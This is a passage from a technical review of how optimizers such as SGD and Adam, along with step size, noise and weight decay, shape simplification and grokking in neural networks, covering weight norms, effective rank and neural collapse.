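Most large models train with Adam, which scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, find the same two time scales for Adam. Under label noise, however, SGD lowers the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, while Adam lowers the sum of their square roots. Take two solutions with diagonal entries (4, 0) and (1.5, 1.5). The second has the smaller sum (3 versus 4), but the first has the smaller sum of square roots (2 versus about 2.45). SGD is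 therefore biased toward the second solution and Adam toward the first, which concentrates the curvature in one parameter.

This preference helps on some problems and hurts on others. In a sparse regression with 10,000 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero, Adam's test loss dropped abruptly towards zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as the number of examples grew. In matrix factorization, where the true solution had low rank, Adam ended with a higher test loss than SGD. Adam's own measure had fallen sharply while the ordinary trace stayed high, so someone who tracked only the trace could conclude that an Adam run wasn't simplifying. The theory covers momentum, which doesn't change the target, but it doesn't cover weight decay, so it doesn't extend to AdamW, which uses decoupled weight decay.

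### When the drift leads to sharper solutions

Noise doesn't always favour flat minima. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solve a model in which SGD can drift towards sharper solutions even though flatter ones fit the data equally well. The model is a deep linear network, a product of weight matrices, with several outputs and noisy labels. They start from earlier theory in which SGD with small steps minimizes the loss plus a small penalty:

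(η/4) × the average squared size of the gradient over batches

Among solutions with the same loss, SGD therefore settles at the one where the gradient fluctuates least between batches. This solution is the flattest only if the labels are equally noisy for every output. If one output has noisier labels than another, SGD can reduce the fluctuations by making the network less sensitive in the noisier output's direction, but this increases curvature elsewhere.

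If the label noise on two outputs differs in standard deviation by a factor of 10, a network with many layers ends up about three times as sharp as the flattest solution, according to the paper's formula applied to the simplest choice of inputs and target. If the noise differs by a factor of 100, the network ends up about 25 times as sharp.

This is consistent with the result of Li, Wang and Arora, whose label-noise model has a single output, so its noise cannot be unequal across outputs. When Xu and colleagues trained nonlinear networks, including transformers, more unequal label noise again led to sharper solutions. They conjecture that language models may sharpen for this reason, because words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. Their theory describes only where training ends, not how it gets there, and applies only to small step sizes.

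Their experiments directly test the role of noise. In a linear network that was becoming sharper under SGD, they switched to updates computed from the whole training set, and the sharpening stopped. The same switch can be made in a branch of the training run from any plateau if the dataset is small enough. For a larger dataset, using a much bigger batch is the closest alternative. Keeping η and λ fixed leaves the effect of weight decay unchanged, so if simplification continues at the same rate, weight decay is probably causing it.

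### Large step sizes

The results above describe small steps near the zero-loss set. Many training runs instead keep the step size large for a long time. Their training loss drops quickly, then levels off well above zero until the step size is reduced. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) call this plateau loss stabilization and find that longer plateaus lead to better generalization afterwards.

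The plateau comes from the parameters bouncing across a steep valley. In a one-parameter model, over a range of step sizes, the loss provably stays within a band above zero and the parameter eventually switches sides of the valley at every step.

Because the loss stays up, so does the noise. For squared error, the strength of the batch noise is proportional to the training loss. If the loss stabilizes at a level δ, the slower movement underneath the bouncing is approximately

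dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηδ) φ(X)ᵀ dB

The first term is ordinary gradient descent on the loss L. In the second, dB stands for random fluctuations, one for each training example. The matrix φ(X) has a row for each example and a column for each parameter, and each entry measures how much the output on that example changes when that parameter changes. A parameter therefore receives more noise the more strongly it affects the outputs, and none if it doesn't affect them.

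Noise of this kind tends to shrink whatever it multiplies. If a quantity rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, it ends at 99% of its starting value. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise shrinks the columns of φ(X) in the same way, except where they are needed to fit the data. In a ReLU network, each unit would then respond to as few training examples as possible, and units that respond to similar examples would become alike. The effect has been proven for a simple linear model but not for networks in general.

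They measure the outcome with the feature sparsity coefficient, the average fraction of a layer's units that are active and distinct on a training example. Units whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.95 count as one. If 40 of a layer's 100 units are active on a typical image but form only 25 distinct groups, the coefficient is 25%. Despite the name, a lower value means sparser features. They also compute the rank of φ(X), but only for small networks, because for a large image classifier this matrix would have about 50,000 rows and 20 million columns.

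The experiments used no weight decay, so it can't explain the results. One set trained small networks with 10 units per hidden layer to imitate a network with two per layer. Every run reached a training loss of about 0.001, but runs with a longer plateau had a lower test loss, a lower rank and sparser features. Another set trained DenseNet, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet.

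| DenseNet | Small steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|
| Feature sparsity coefficient near the output | about 50–60% | about 10–20% |
| Test error on CIFAR-100, without momentum or data augmentation | 60% | 35% |

The coefficient fell gradually during the plateau until the researchers reduced the step size. They caution that although sparsity and test error improved together, nobody has shown that one causes the other on natural images. The step-size schedule could affect each separately.

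Large steps and noise seem to work together. In the uv model, bouncing alone would shrink the imbalance, because e never settles at zero. In a linear model with 200 coefficients, though, gradient descent with large steps but no batch noise didn't generally find the sparsest solution. SGD with small steps didn't find it either. Steps can also be too large. In one regression task, they made the network so simple that it could no longer fit all the training points.

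A practitioner can test for this effect by starting branches at several points along the plateau, reducing the step size in each, and training them to the same loss. If training longer on the plateau causes the simplification, later branches should have sparser features. With weight decay, each extra step at a large η also adds decay, so the comparison needs a second set of branches with λ = 0. Under schedules that lower the step size continuously, simplification and fitting can happen at the same time, without a visible plateau.

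### Stochastic collapse

Noise can also remove parts of a network altogether. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies regions of parameter space that SGD cannot leave once it has entered them. In one such region, a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, provided the unit's response to a zero input is also zero. The unit contributes nothing to the output and its weights receive no gradient, so the network has effectively lost it. In another, two units in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights. Every update changes them equally, so they remain copies of each other.

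Being unable to leave a region doesn't explain why training would enter it. The reason is again noise that shrinks what it multiplies, since the noise that could push the parameters away fades as they approach the region. In one dimension, with the region at θ = 0, it attracts the parameter if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

Here L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero, and D″(0) measures how quickly the noise grows with distance from zero. The noise term is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. If this term is large enough, the sum is positive even when the curvature is negative, so SGD can settle at a local maximum of the loss.

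The loss L = ¼(θ² − 1)² shows the effect. It has minima at θ = 1 and θ = −1 and a local maximum at θ = 0, where its curvature is −1. If the noise has strength ζθ, then D″(0) = ζ². For small ζ, θ stays near one of the minima. Once ζ exceeds √2 (about 1.41), θ collapses to the local maximum at zero and stays there.

Unlike drift along the zero-loss set, collapse can therefore increase the training loss. The loss curve barely changes when the lost unit was contributing little, and the analysis of a two-layer linear network suggests that this is usually so. In that network, SGD fails to learn any pattern in the data whose strength is below ηζ²/2, where ζ now measures the overall gradient noise. Weak patterns are often noise in the training data, so ignoring them helps the network generalize.

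Lowering the step size lowers the threshold, so some of the suppressed patterns can grow back. But the longer the network has trained with large steps, the closer the weights of these patterns are to zero, and the longer the patterns take to recover. Strong patterns recover first. This would explain why a long plateau improves the result after the step size drops.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues found signs of collapse in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, many layers contained large groups of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. They counted the independent units by leaving out units whose weights were below 10% of the largest in the layer and merging units whose weights differed by no more than 10%. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units.

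They also tested the prediction about plateaus. With a learning rate of 0.1, the training loss and test accuracy had both levelled off by step 10,000. They kept training for different lengths of time before reducing the rate to 0.01. The longer they waited, the fewer independent units remained when they reduced the rate, and the higher the test accuracy was afterwards. This fits the theory, but the waiting time could have changed other things that affect accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish that collapse caused the improvement.

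In theory, the noise is proportional to η divided by the batch size, so smaller batches should have the same effect as a larger learning rate. In the experiments, however, changing the batch size affected the number of independent units in complicated ways. The learning rate had a more orderly effect, so it is the better setting to vary when testing for collapse, with ηλ held fixed to keep the pull of weight decay per step the same.

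## Measuring weight norms

The weight norm takes less compute than any other measure of simplification, but it is one of the hardest to interpret. Some networks grok as their norm falls to a characteristic level, while others grok as it rises. In a network with normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard size, the norm can change tenfold without affecting the output.

### What to log

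Computing the squared norm takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A training step takes about six operations per parameter for every token in the batch, so with 2,048 tokens per batch, logging the norm at every step adds less than 0.02% to the arithmetic. The calculation needs no data, so anyone with saved checkpoints can also do it after the run.

Recording the norm of each layer takes no extra computation, because the total norm is computed from the layer norms: its square is the sum of their squares. The total can stay flat while one layer shrinks and another grows. For example, two layers with norms of 6 and 8 have a total norm of 10, and the total is still 10 if the norms change to 8 and 6.

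It is also worth logging how far each step moves the weights, relative to their size:

r = ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖ / ‖θₜ‖

This requires a copy of the previous parameters, or access to the optimizer's update before it is applied. Checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart aren't enough, because the updates between them partly cancel.

Weight decay gives a baseline for how fast the norm should fall. Decoupled decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, so with η = 0.001 and λ = 1 it would halve the norm about every 690 steps without gradient updates. If the measured norm falls this fast, the gradient updates are offsetting little of the decay, and a slower fall means that they are offsetting more of it.

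### The case for a critical norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain grokking by how training and test loss depend on the weight norm. They trained networks at a series of fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded both losses. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high for very small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point near a norm they call w_c.

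A network that starts above w_c fits its training data first, and weight decay then slowly brings the norm down. The time follows the same logarithmic rule as in Kim's calculation. At a decay rate of γ, getting from a norm of w₀ to w_c takes

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

In a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, the time to generalize varied roughly as 1/γ over about two orders of magnitude. The weight norm rose at first, peaked while the network was overfitting, and fell below its starting value as the network generalized. Starting the network at 0.8 times the usual norm and holding the norm fixed almost eliminated the delay before generalization.

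The formula can't explain the whole delay, though. That transformer copied the setup of Nanda and colleagues, whose network needed around 10,000 steps to generalize. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay alone would have shrunk the norm by a factor of about 22,000 in that time. Liu and colleagues' fuller model adds a second phase, in which the training loss counteracts further shrinking and the network drifts towards a better internal representation of the numbers. The length of this phase is also proportional to 1/γ.

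They also produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules by training on little data and starting with unusually large weights. The image result is weak evidence about normal training. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) re-examined it and found that the network's internal representation of the images got worse before test accuracy rose. Final accuracy was only about 80%, while a support vector machine, a much older method, reaches almost 98% on the same task. The delay in test accuracy disappeared with ordinary starting weights and the full dataset.

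If a critical norm exists, different networks learning the same task should grok at similar norms. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, recorded the norm at grokking in six configurations trained on addition modulo 97. To compare networks of different sizes, they divided the norm by the square root of the number of parameters, which gives the root-mean-square (RMS) weight.

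| Configuration | Steps from memorizing to grokking | RMS weight at grokking |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, width 256, GELU | 32,000 | 0.0695 |
| MLP, width 512, GELU, λ = 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.0236 |
| MLP, width 512, GELU, λ = 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.0225 |
| MLP, width 512, ReLU, λ = 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.0219 |
| Transformer, width 512, λ = 1 | 58,000 | 0.0254 |
| Transformer, width 512, λ = 5 | 12,000 | 0.0160 |

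An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain stack of layers, and GELU is an activation function similar to ReLU but smoother. The five networks of width 512 grokked at an average of 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. The sixth network, which was narrower, grokked at three times that average, so only the five wider networks agree. Each row is a single run.

The agreement also depends on the choice of norm. Based on the dimensions in the paper, the transformers have nearly three times as many parameters as the wide MLPs, so if the RMS weights were equal, the transformers' total norm would be about 1.7 times as large.

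Manir and Rupa conclude that the activation function affects how fast the weight norm falls, but not the norm at which the network groks. They report that ReLU took 6.9 times as long as GELU to reach the same norm, but those two runs also differed in weight decay. At the same weight decay, ReLU took 3.3 times as long.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) separately measured weight norms in small MLPs. In all 14 tracked runs with a real delay between memorization and generalization, the norm fell during the delay, to a median of 0.42 times its value at memorization. The norm at memorization did not predict when a run would grok (rank correlation 0.06), but runs whose norm fell faster grokked sooner. Across 297 runs that grokked, the time to generalize scaled as λ^−0.64, where λ is the weight decay. Doubling the weight decay therefore shortened that time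 by a factor of about 1.6, compared with the factor of 2 that *Omnigrok* predicts.

All these results are correlations. The norm might fall because the network has already found a solution that needs smaller weights, as in the circuit-efficiency theory. Researchers have to control the norm directly to separate cause from effect.

### Holding the norm fixed

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports such an experiment. The researchers first trained a small MLP normally on 40% of the table for addition modulo 59 and recorded its weight norm, about 54.6, when test accuracy reached 90%. They then retrained the network from the same starting weights on the same data. Once it had memorized the training set, they rescaled all its weights after every step to keep the norm at ρ times 54.6. They used four values of ρ and four learning rates, with 16 random seeds for each combination. The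 table gives the median number of steps to grokking.

| Held norm | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (ρ = 0.85) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 (ρ = 1.00) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (ρ = 1.15) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (ρ = 1.30) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The network grokked at every held norm, so grokking did not require a particular norm. In two of the cells at ρ = 1.30, a few seeds had not grokked by the end of the 30,000 steps. Stopping those runs at 10,000 steps would have made it look as if a high norm prevents grokking.

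The time to grok rose steeply with the norm, approximately as

T ∝ exp(7.5ρ)

Each increase of 0.15 in ρ therefore multiplies the time by about 3. A finer sweep of ten levels fitted this curve closely up to ρ = 1.25, but above that the time rose more slowly. Repeating the experiment with moduli of 41, 53 and 71 gave exponents between 7.1 and 7.9. A norm can also be too low, since with a modulus of 31, networks held at ρ = 0.85 never grokked within the budget.

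Two controls make the result more convincing. At ρ = 1, the program rescaled the weights at every step, as it did elsewhere, but the network grokked at about the normal time, so the rescaling itself doesn't cause the delay. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect because training soon brought the norm back. This fits Kataria's finding that the norm at memorization predicts nothing, and it means that shrinking a checkpoint's weights once is unlikely to speed up a run.

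Another control is less complete. Holding the norm low could simply be a form of stronger weight decay, and the researchers accept this for ρ below 1. They argue that the delays above ρ = 1 are different, because no weight-decay setting produces norms of 63 to 71. But they compared only settings with λ of 1 and higher. Elsewhere in the paper, networks trained normally with λ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, so weak decay can reach at least the lower end of that range.

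### Grokking while the norm rises

A falling norm isn't necessary for grokking. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its norm increased. The same happened on a regression problem simple enough to analyse mathematically.

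Kumar and colleagues explain delayed generalization by arguing that a network can begin in a lazy regime, in which it fits the training data by making small changes to its weights while its internal features stay almost the same. It generalizes later, when the features change. Large starting weights make a network lazier, but so does multiplying its output by a large constant α. In a two-layer network, doubling the starting weights has about the same effect as multiplying α by four. Kumar and colleagues eliminated the delay on the image task from *Omnigrok* by lowering α while keeping the starting norm fixed.

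The boundary between lazy and later training is less sharp than this account implies. Chou and colleagues tracked how well a network's features separate the answers. In every task they tried, a substantial part of the improvement came before test accuracy began to rise.

*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) also reports networks that grokked without weight decay while their norms rose continuously. These networks learned partly by imitating the output of another network that had already grokked on a related task. Networks trained with neither weight decay nor this imitation did not grok within 15,000 steps. The experiment shows that a general solution can have a large norm, but it gives little evidence about how a network finds one unaided.

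The norm can also fall without indicating whether a network is generalizing. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained MLPs with 4, 8 and 12 layers to recognize handwritten digits. At each depth, they compared two runs with different amounts of training data. Test accuracy differed clearly between the runs over the course of training, but the norm curves largely overlapped and fell smoothly, with no visible change when either network began to generalize. The rank of the features did differ between the runs. The networks started with weights eight times the usual size, so both norm curves may mostly reflect the decay of that excess.

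### Norm or effective learning rate?

A smaller norm makes each update larger relative to the weights. The benefit of a falling norm might come from this increase, as Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*. They call the size of the updates relative to the weights the effective learning rate.

Researchers trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In half of the experiment, they periodically rescaled the weights to their starting norm. These networks generalized quickly and consistently, although their norm never fell much below its initial value. Networks whose norm could vary needed strong weight decay to do as well. In a related experiment, they trained networks for up to several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking, then raised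 it. Raising it to 0.01 triggered grokking, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

An image-classification experiment shows why the ratio r is more useful than update size alone. Two networks received updates of similar size, but the weight norm grew in one and stayed fixed in the other. When new training data arrived, the features changed much less in the network with the growing norm.

A high effective learning rate wasn't always enough for a network to generalize. When Lyle and colleagues added normalization layers to the transformer, the networks held at their starting norm failed to generalize. The normalization made the inputs to the attention mechanism too large, and a network with fixed norms could not reduce them. Applying weight decay to the scale factors inside the normalization layers solved the problem.

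They held the norm at only one level, so their experiment could not measure the effect of changing the norm at a fixed effective learning rate. The clamp experiment can, since it varied the norm and learning rate separately. With the Adam family of optimizers, the effective learning rate is roughly the learning rate η divided by the norm. The network held at a norm of 71.0 with η = 0.008 had an effective learning rate about five times as high as the one held at 46.4 with η = 0.001, but took 11 times as long to grok. In that network, at least, the norm had an effect beyond its influence on relative update size.

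### How far the clamp result reconciles the two sides

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* proposes that the critical norm is simply the norm a network has reached by the time it groks under ordinary weight decay. This would explain why similar runs grok at similar norms, and why a network held above that level still groks eventually. It also fits the finding that the norm at grokking is lower when weight decay is stronger, falling from about 63 at λ = 0.3 to 55 at λ = 1 and 49 at λ = 3.

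The explanation allows grokking at a rising norm but doesn't predict when it will happen. The clamping experiments held the norm constant and always used weight decay, whereas Kumar and colleagues used no weight decay and saw the norm rise.

Output scale probably links the weight norm to the delay. In a network without normalization, larger weights also produce larger outputs. Clamping the norm changes both, so it can't separate their effects on the delay. Kumar and colleagues changed the output scale alone, and this was enough to create or remove grokking. The clamping study reaches a similar conclusion, that the norm controls the timing only where it sets the scale of the network's function.

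Even then, the exponent differs between networks. In a one-layer attention model without normalization, the exponent was about 15, so a norm 15% above the usual level multiplied the time to grok by about 10 instead of 3.

The result held only partly for sparse parity, a task where the network must learn which few of its many input bits determine the answer. Weight decay again set the norm at grokking, and the learning rate hardly affected it, but this time the norm varied with the amount of training data. Networks clamped at a high norm behaved like networks with weaker weight decay, so clamping revealed no effect of the norm separate from that of weight decay.

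All the clamp results come from one small research group in Hanoi, which has published its code and the results for each seed. The group's companion paper, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), points to a different signal, the spectrum of the network's representations. In a control with matched norms, this spectrum narrowed before the network generalized, and a change in norm did not explain it.

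A practitioner can run a simpler version of the clamp on a real plateau by training two branches from the same checkpoint, one normally and one with the weights rescaled after every step to keep the checkpoint's norm. If test accuracy rises at the same time in both, the falling norm was not needed for the improvement. If it rises later in the clamped branch, the norm matters in that network, through either the output scale or the effective learning rate.

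### Normalization layers

A standard normalization layer subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a weight matrix W produces the signals (1, 2, 3). Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is about 0.82, so the layer passes on (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Multiplying W by 10 changes the signals to (10, 20, 30), with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 8.2. The layer still passes on (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the rest of the network behaves as before.

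The rescaling does affect learning. Since the loss is the same at W and αW for any positive α, the gradient at αW is 1/α times the gradient at W. If the weights are ten times as large, the gradient is a tenth as large, so a step of gradient descent changes the weights by a hundredth as much relative to their size. Lyle and colleagues therefore define the effective learning rate as η/‖θ‖² for gradient descent. For Adam it is η/‖θ‖, because the size of Adam's updates hardly depends on the size of the gradient. Halving the norm is then equivalent to quadrupling the learning rate under gradient descent, or doubling it under Adam.

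The same symmetry produces a recognizable pattern in the logs. Moving W towards or away from zero doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to W. By Pythagoras, each perpendicular update increases ‖W‖² by the square of its own length. Decoupled weight decay reduces ‖W‖² by about 2ηλ‖W‖² per step. The norm stops changing when the two effects balance, which happens when

r ≈ √(2ηλ)

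With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, r settles at about 1.4%. This value is approximate for Adam, because its updates are not exactly perpendicular to the weights. If the length of the updates is proportional to η, the norm settles at a level proportional to √(η/λ). Cutting the learning rate to a quarter then eventually halves the norm, even if the function the network computes stays the same. So if the norm falls after every cut in the learning rate while r stays close to √(2ηλ), the fall is poor evidence of simplification.

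To test whether the norm of the weights feeding a normalization layer reflects the network's function, researchers can double those weights and their biases in a copy of a checkpoint, then run the original and the copy on the same inputs. If the outputs agree up to rounding, the norm gives no information about the function. In most transformers, each normalization layer acts on a running sum of many layers' outputs, so the test has to double every matrix and bias that adds to the sum, including the token embeddings.

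The unembedding, the matrix that produces the logits, comes after the last normalization layer, so its size still affects the output. In the clamp paper's transformer with normalization, the total norm at grokking varied by 15 to 17% as the amount of training data changed, while the norm of the unembedding varied by only 3 to 5%. Holding the unembedding above its usual norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of 2, and holding other groups of weights had comparable effects. For such a network, the log should therefore record the unembedding and the normalization layers' scale factors separately from the total norm.

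## Measuring the effective dimension of weights and activations

The weight norm measures a layer's total strength, and effective dimension measures how many directions share it. Multiplying a weight matrix by 10 makes its norm ten times as large but leaves its effective dimension unchanged, so effective dimension avoids the main problem with norms in networks that have normalization layers. Measures of effective dimension have their own problems, though, and several different quantities are called "effective rank".

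### From a spectrum to a number

Most measures of effective dimension start from a list of numbers, one for each direction. For a weight matrix, these are the singular values. For activations, researchers run a fixed set of examples (the probe set) through the network, record the activations in one layer and subtract their average. The eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix give the variance in each direction.

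Dividing each number by the total gives shares p₁ to p_d that add up to 1. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Normalized spectral entropy divides the same entropy by its largest possible value, so it runs from 0 to 1:

normalized entropy = (−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln d

The participation ratio uses squares instead of logarithms:

participation ratio = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

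| Shares | Effective rank | Normalized entropy | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 3.36 | 0.88 | 2.91 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 1.53 | 0.31 | 1.23 |

In the second row, the entropy is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 4 + 0.25 ln 8 = 1.213, and exp(1.213) = 3.36. The squared shares add up to 0.344, so the participation ratio is 1/0.344 = 2.91. It is lower because squaring gives small shares less influence.

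Converting a normalized entropy into a number of directions requires the layer's width. A value of 0.6 corresponds to an effective rank of about 18 in a layer with 128 units and about 42 in a layer with 512.

The formula also varies between papers. The original definition of effective rank uses singular values, while *At-Grok Is Not Converged* uses their squares. For a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the first version gives 3.36 and the second 2.28. *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the exponential and divides the entropy by the rank of the matrix. Equal singular values then give a score of 0.35 for a matrix of rank 4 but only 0.04 for one of rank 128. This score is useful for tracking one matrix over time, but not for judging which of two matrices of different sizes is simpler.

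Numerical rank is a cruder measure that counts the eigenvalues above a cutoff. With a cutoff of one-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, all three spectra in the table have rank 4. Fan and colleagues use a cutoff that depends on the floating-point precision and can depend on the number of examples, so the same network can have different ranks in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point among the activations, even when the points lie on a curved surface. Points spread evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1. A common estimator takes each of m probe examples and divides the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If μᵢ is this ratio for example i, then

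intrinsic dimension ≈ m / Σ ln μᵢ

In high dimensions, an example's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. If the second is typically about 10% farther than the first, the estimate is about 10. The estimator fails when two examples produce identical activations, because the distance to the nearest neighbour is then zero.

| Measure | Data | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank or normalized entropy of weights | None | Singular values of the matrix |
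| Effective rank or normalized entropy of activations | More probe examples than units | Covariance matrix and its eigenvalues |
| Participation ratio | As above | One matrix product, if the shares come from eigenvalues or squared singular values |
| Intrinsic dimension | Probe examples with distinct activations | Distances between all pairs of examples |

The probe set has to be larger than the layer because N centred examples span at most N − 1 directions. With 50 examples, the measured effective dimension of a 128-unit layer can't exceed 49, whatever the network has learned. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* reports that monitoring normalized entropy adds less than 1% overhead to a training step in its small networks. Estimating intrinsic dimension requires about 2 million pairwise distances even for 2,000 examples.

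### Neural collapse

The best-documented fall in effective dimension happens in the last hidden layer of image classifiers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training such networks after they classified essentially every training image correctly. The training error stayed at about zero while the cross-entropy loss kept falling slowly towards zero, and the activations settled into a simple geometric pattern called neural collapse, which has four properties.

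| Property | Quantity that falls towards zero |
|---|---|
| All images of a class produce nearly the same activations | Spread within classes, relative to the spread between class averages |
| The class averages are equally far from the overall average and as widely separated in angle as possible | Differences among these distances, and the angles' departure from the widest possible |
| The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average | Distance between the two sets of vectors after rescaling |
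| The network picks the class whose average is nearest | Share of test images on which the network and this rule disagree |

The formula for the first quantity is

tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, C is the number of classes, and † marks the pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that ignores directions with no variance.

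Under the second property, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, is −1/(C − 1), so the angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. Vectors arranged like this use C − 1 directions equally. With classes of equal size, a fully collapsed layer therefore has an effective rank and a participation ratio of exactly C − 1. For ten classes, the layer would use 9 directions even if it had 512 units.

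Papyan and colleagues trained three types of network on seven datasets, for 300 or 350 epochs. The quantities in the table generally fell, and continued to fall after the training error reached zero. Growing confidence alone can't explain the decline, because scaling all the activations or output weights by the same factor leaves these quantities unchanged. Papyan and colleagues also prove that, for an idealized output layer, the first two of the four properties imply the other two, so the four aren't independent evidence.

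In 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, test accuracy rose between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch. The median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. The changes ranged from a gain of 3.0 points for DenseNet on STL-10, a small set of photographs, to a loss of 2.7 points for DenseNet on the much larger ImageNet. The networks also became harder to fool with small changes to an image.

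These gains are weak evidence that collapse helps. The researchers chose each network's learning rate by its test error at the last epoch, which favours that epoch in the comparison. They also divided the learning rate by ten twice in every run, which can improve accuracy by itself.

### Does collapse explain generalization?

Papyan and colleagues credited collapse with better generalization. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran disagreed in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), after repeating the measurements on test images. In many of their networks, the training images of each class collapsed almost to a point, but the test images never did. When they increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test images clustered more tightly and the training images less tightly. They concluded that collapse mainly describes how a network fits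 its training data.

Collapse can also discard useful information. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five. If it collapses completely on new images, the activations for every image land on one of two points, and no classifier can use them to identify the kind correctly more than 20% of the time. Hui and colleagues tested a similar case by pre-training networks on two broad classes and then fine-tuning saved checkpoints on the narrower classes within them. Checkpoints with more collapse did worse, but they would generally have come from later in pre-training, so collapse may not be the only cause.

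In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier with an extra loss term that rewarded loose clusters. The term suppressed collapse, but training and validation accuracy stayed the same, so tight clustering wasn't necessary for generalization in that network. Tight clustering isn't sufficient either, since a network could collapse its training images perfectly and still assign new images to the wrong clusters.

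Collapse on the training data is good evidence that the last hidden layer has become simpler, but it doesn't replace a test set.

### Removing layers during training

Even if collapse doesn't explain generalization, it may reveal which layers a network can do without. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, monitor a cheaper version of the first collapse measure:

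tr(Σ_W) / tr(Σ_B)

This is the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between them, and computing it requires no matrix inverse. After every epoch, their method computes the ratio for each layer on a fixed 5% of the training images and compares it with the value after the first epoch. It labels a layer as compressing features if the ratio has fallen and as building them if it has risen. Once no label has changed for 15 epochs, the method removes the compressing layers at the end of the network, attaches a new output layer and continues training.

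The cut removed 35.2% to 94.2% of the parameters and came between 7.9% and 52% of the way through training. Across 21 combinations of network and dataset, accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from full training. The reductions were especially large in VGG networks, which have two layers of 4,096 units connected by nearly 17 million weights.

Two other results make the link to collapse look weaker. Forcing the new output layer into the equal-angle geometry gave the worst results of all the methods compared. Many of the shortened networks also did well when trained from scratch, which suggests the originals had more layers than they needed from the start. The ratio is useful for deciding where to cut, but a successful cut doesn't prove that the network became simpler during training. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and the researchers say transformers may need a different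 signal.

### Feature rank in deep networks

Neural collapse mainly concerns the last hidden layer, but Fan and colleagues measured the numerical rank of activations in every layer of their digit classifiers. In a 12-layer network with a small training set, the ranks began to fall when test accuracy began its delayed rise.

With 7,000 training images, test accuracy rose in two stages. The ranks fell at the start of training, rose during the first stage and fell again during the second, so generalization did not always come with falling rank. The accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each layer's activations was a more consistent sign of generalization, since it rose whenever test accuracy did.

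Compression was concentrated in the later layers. Fan and colleagues counted layers with a rank below 300, out of a possible 400. When they trained on 5,000 images, they found one such layer in the 4-layer network, three in the 8-layer network and six in the 12-layer one. The deeper networks also took longer to generalize. They suspect that the compressed layers contribute to the delay, but didn't test this by removing those layers.

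### Singular values during training

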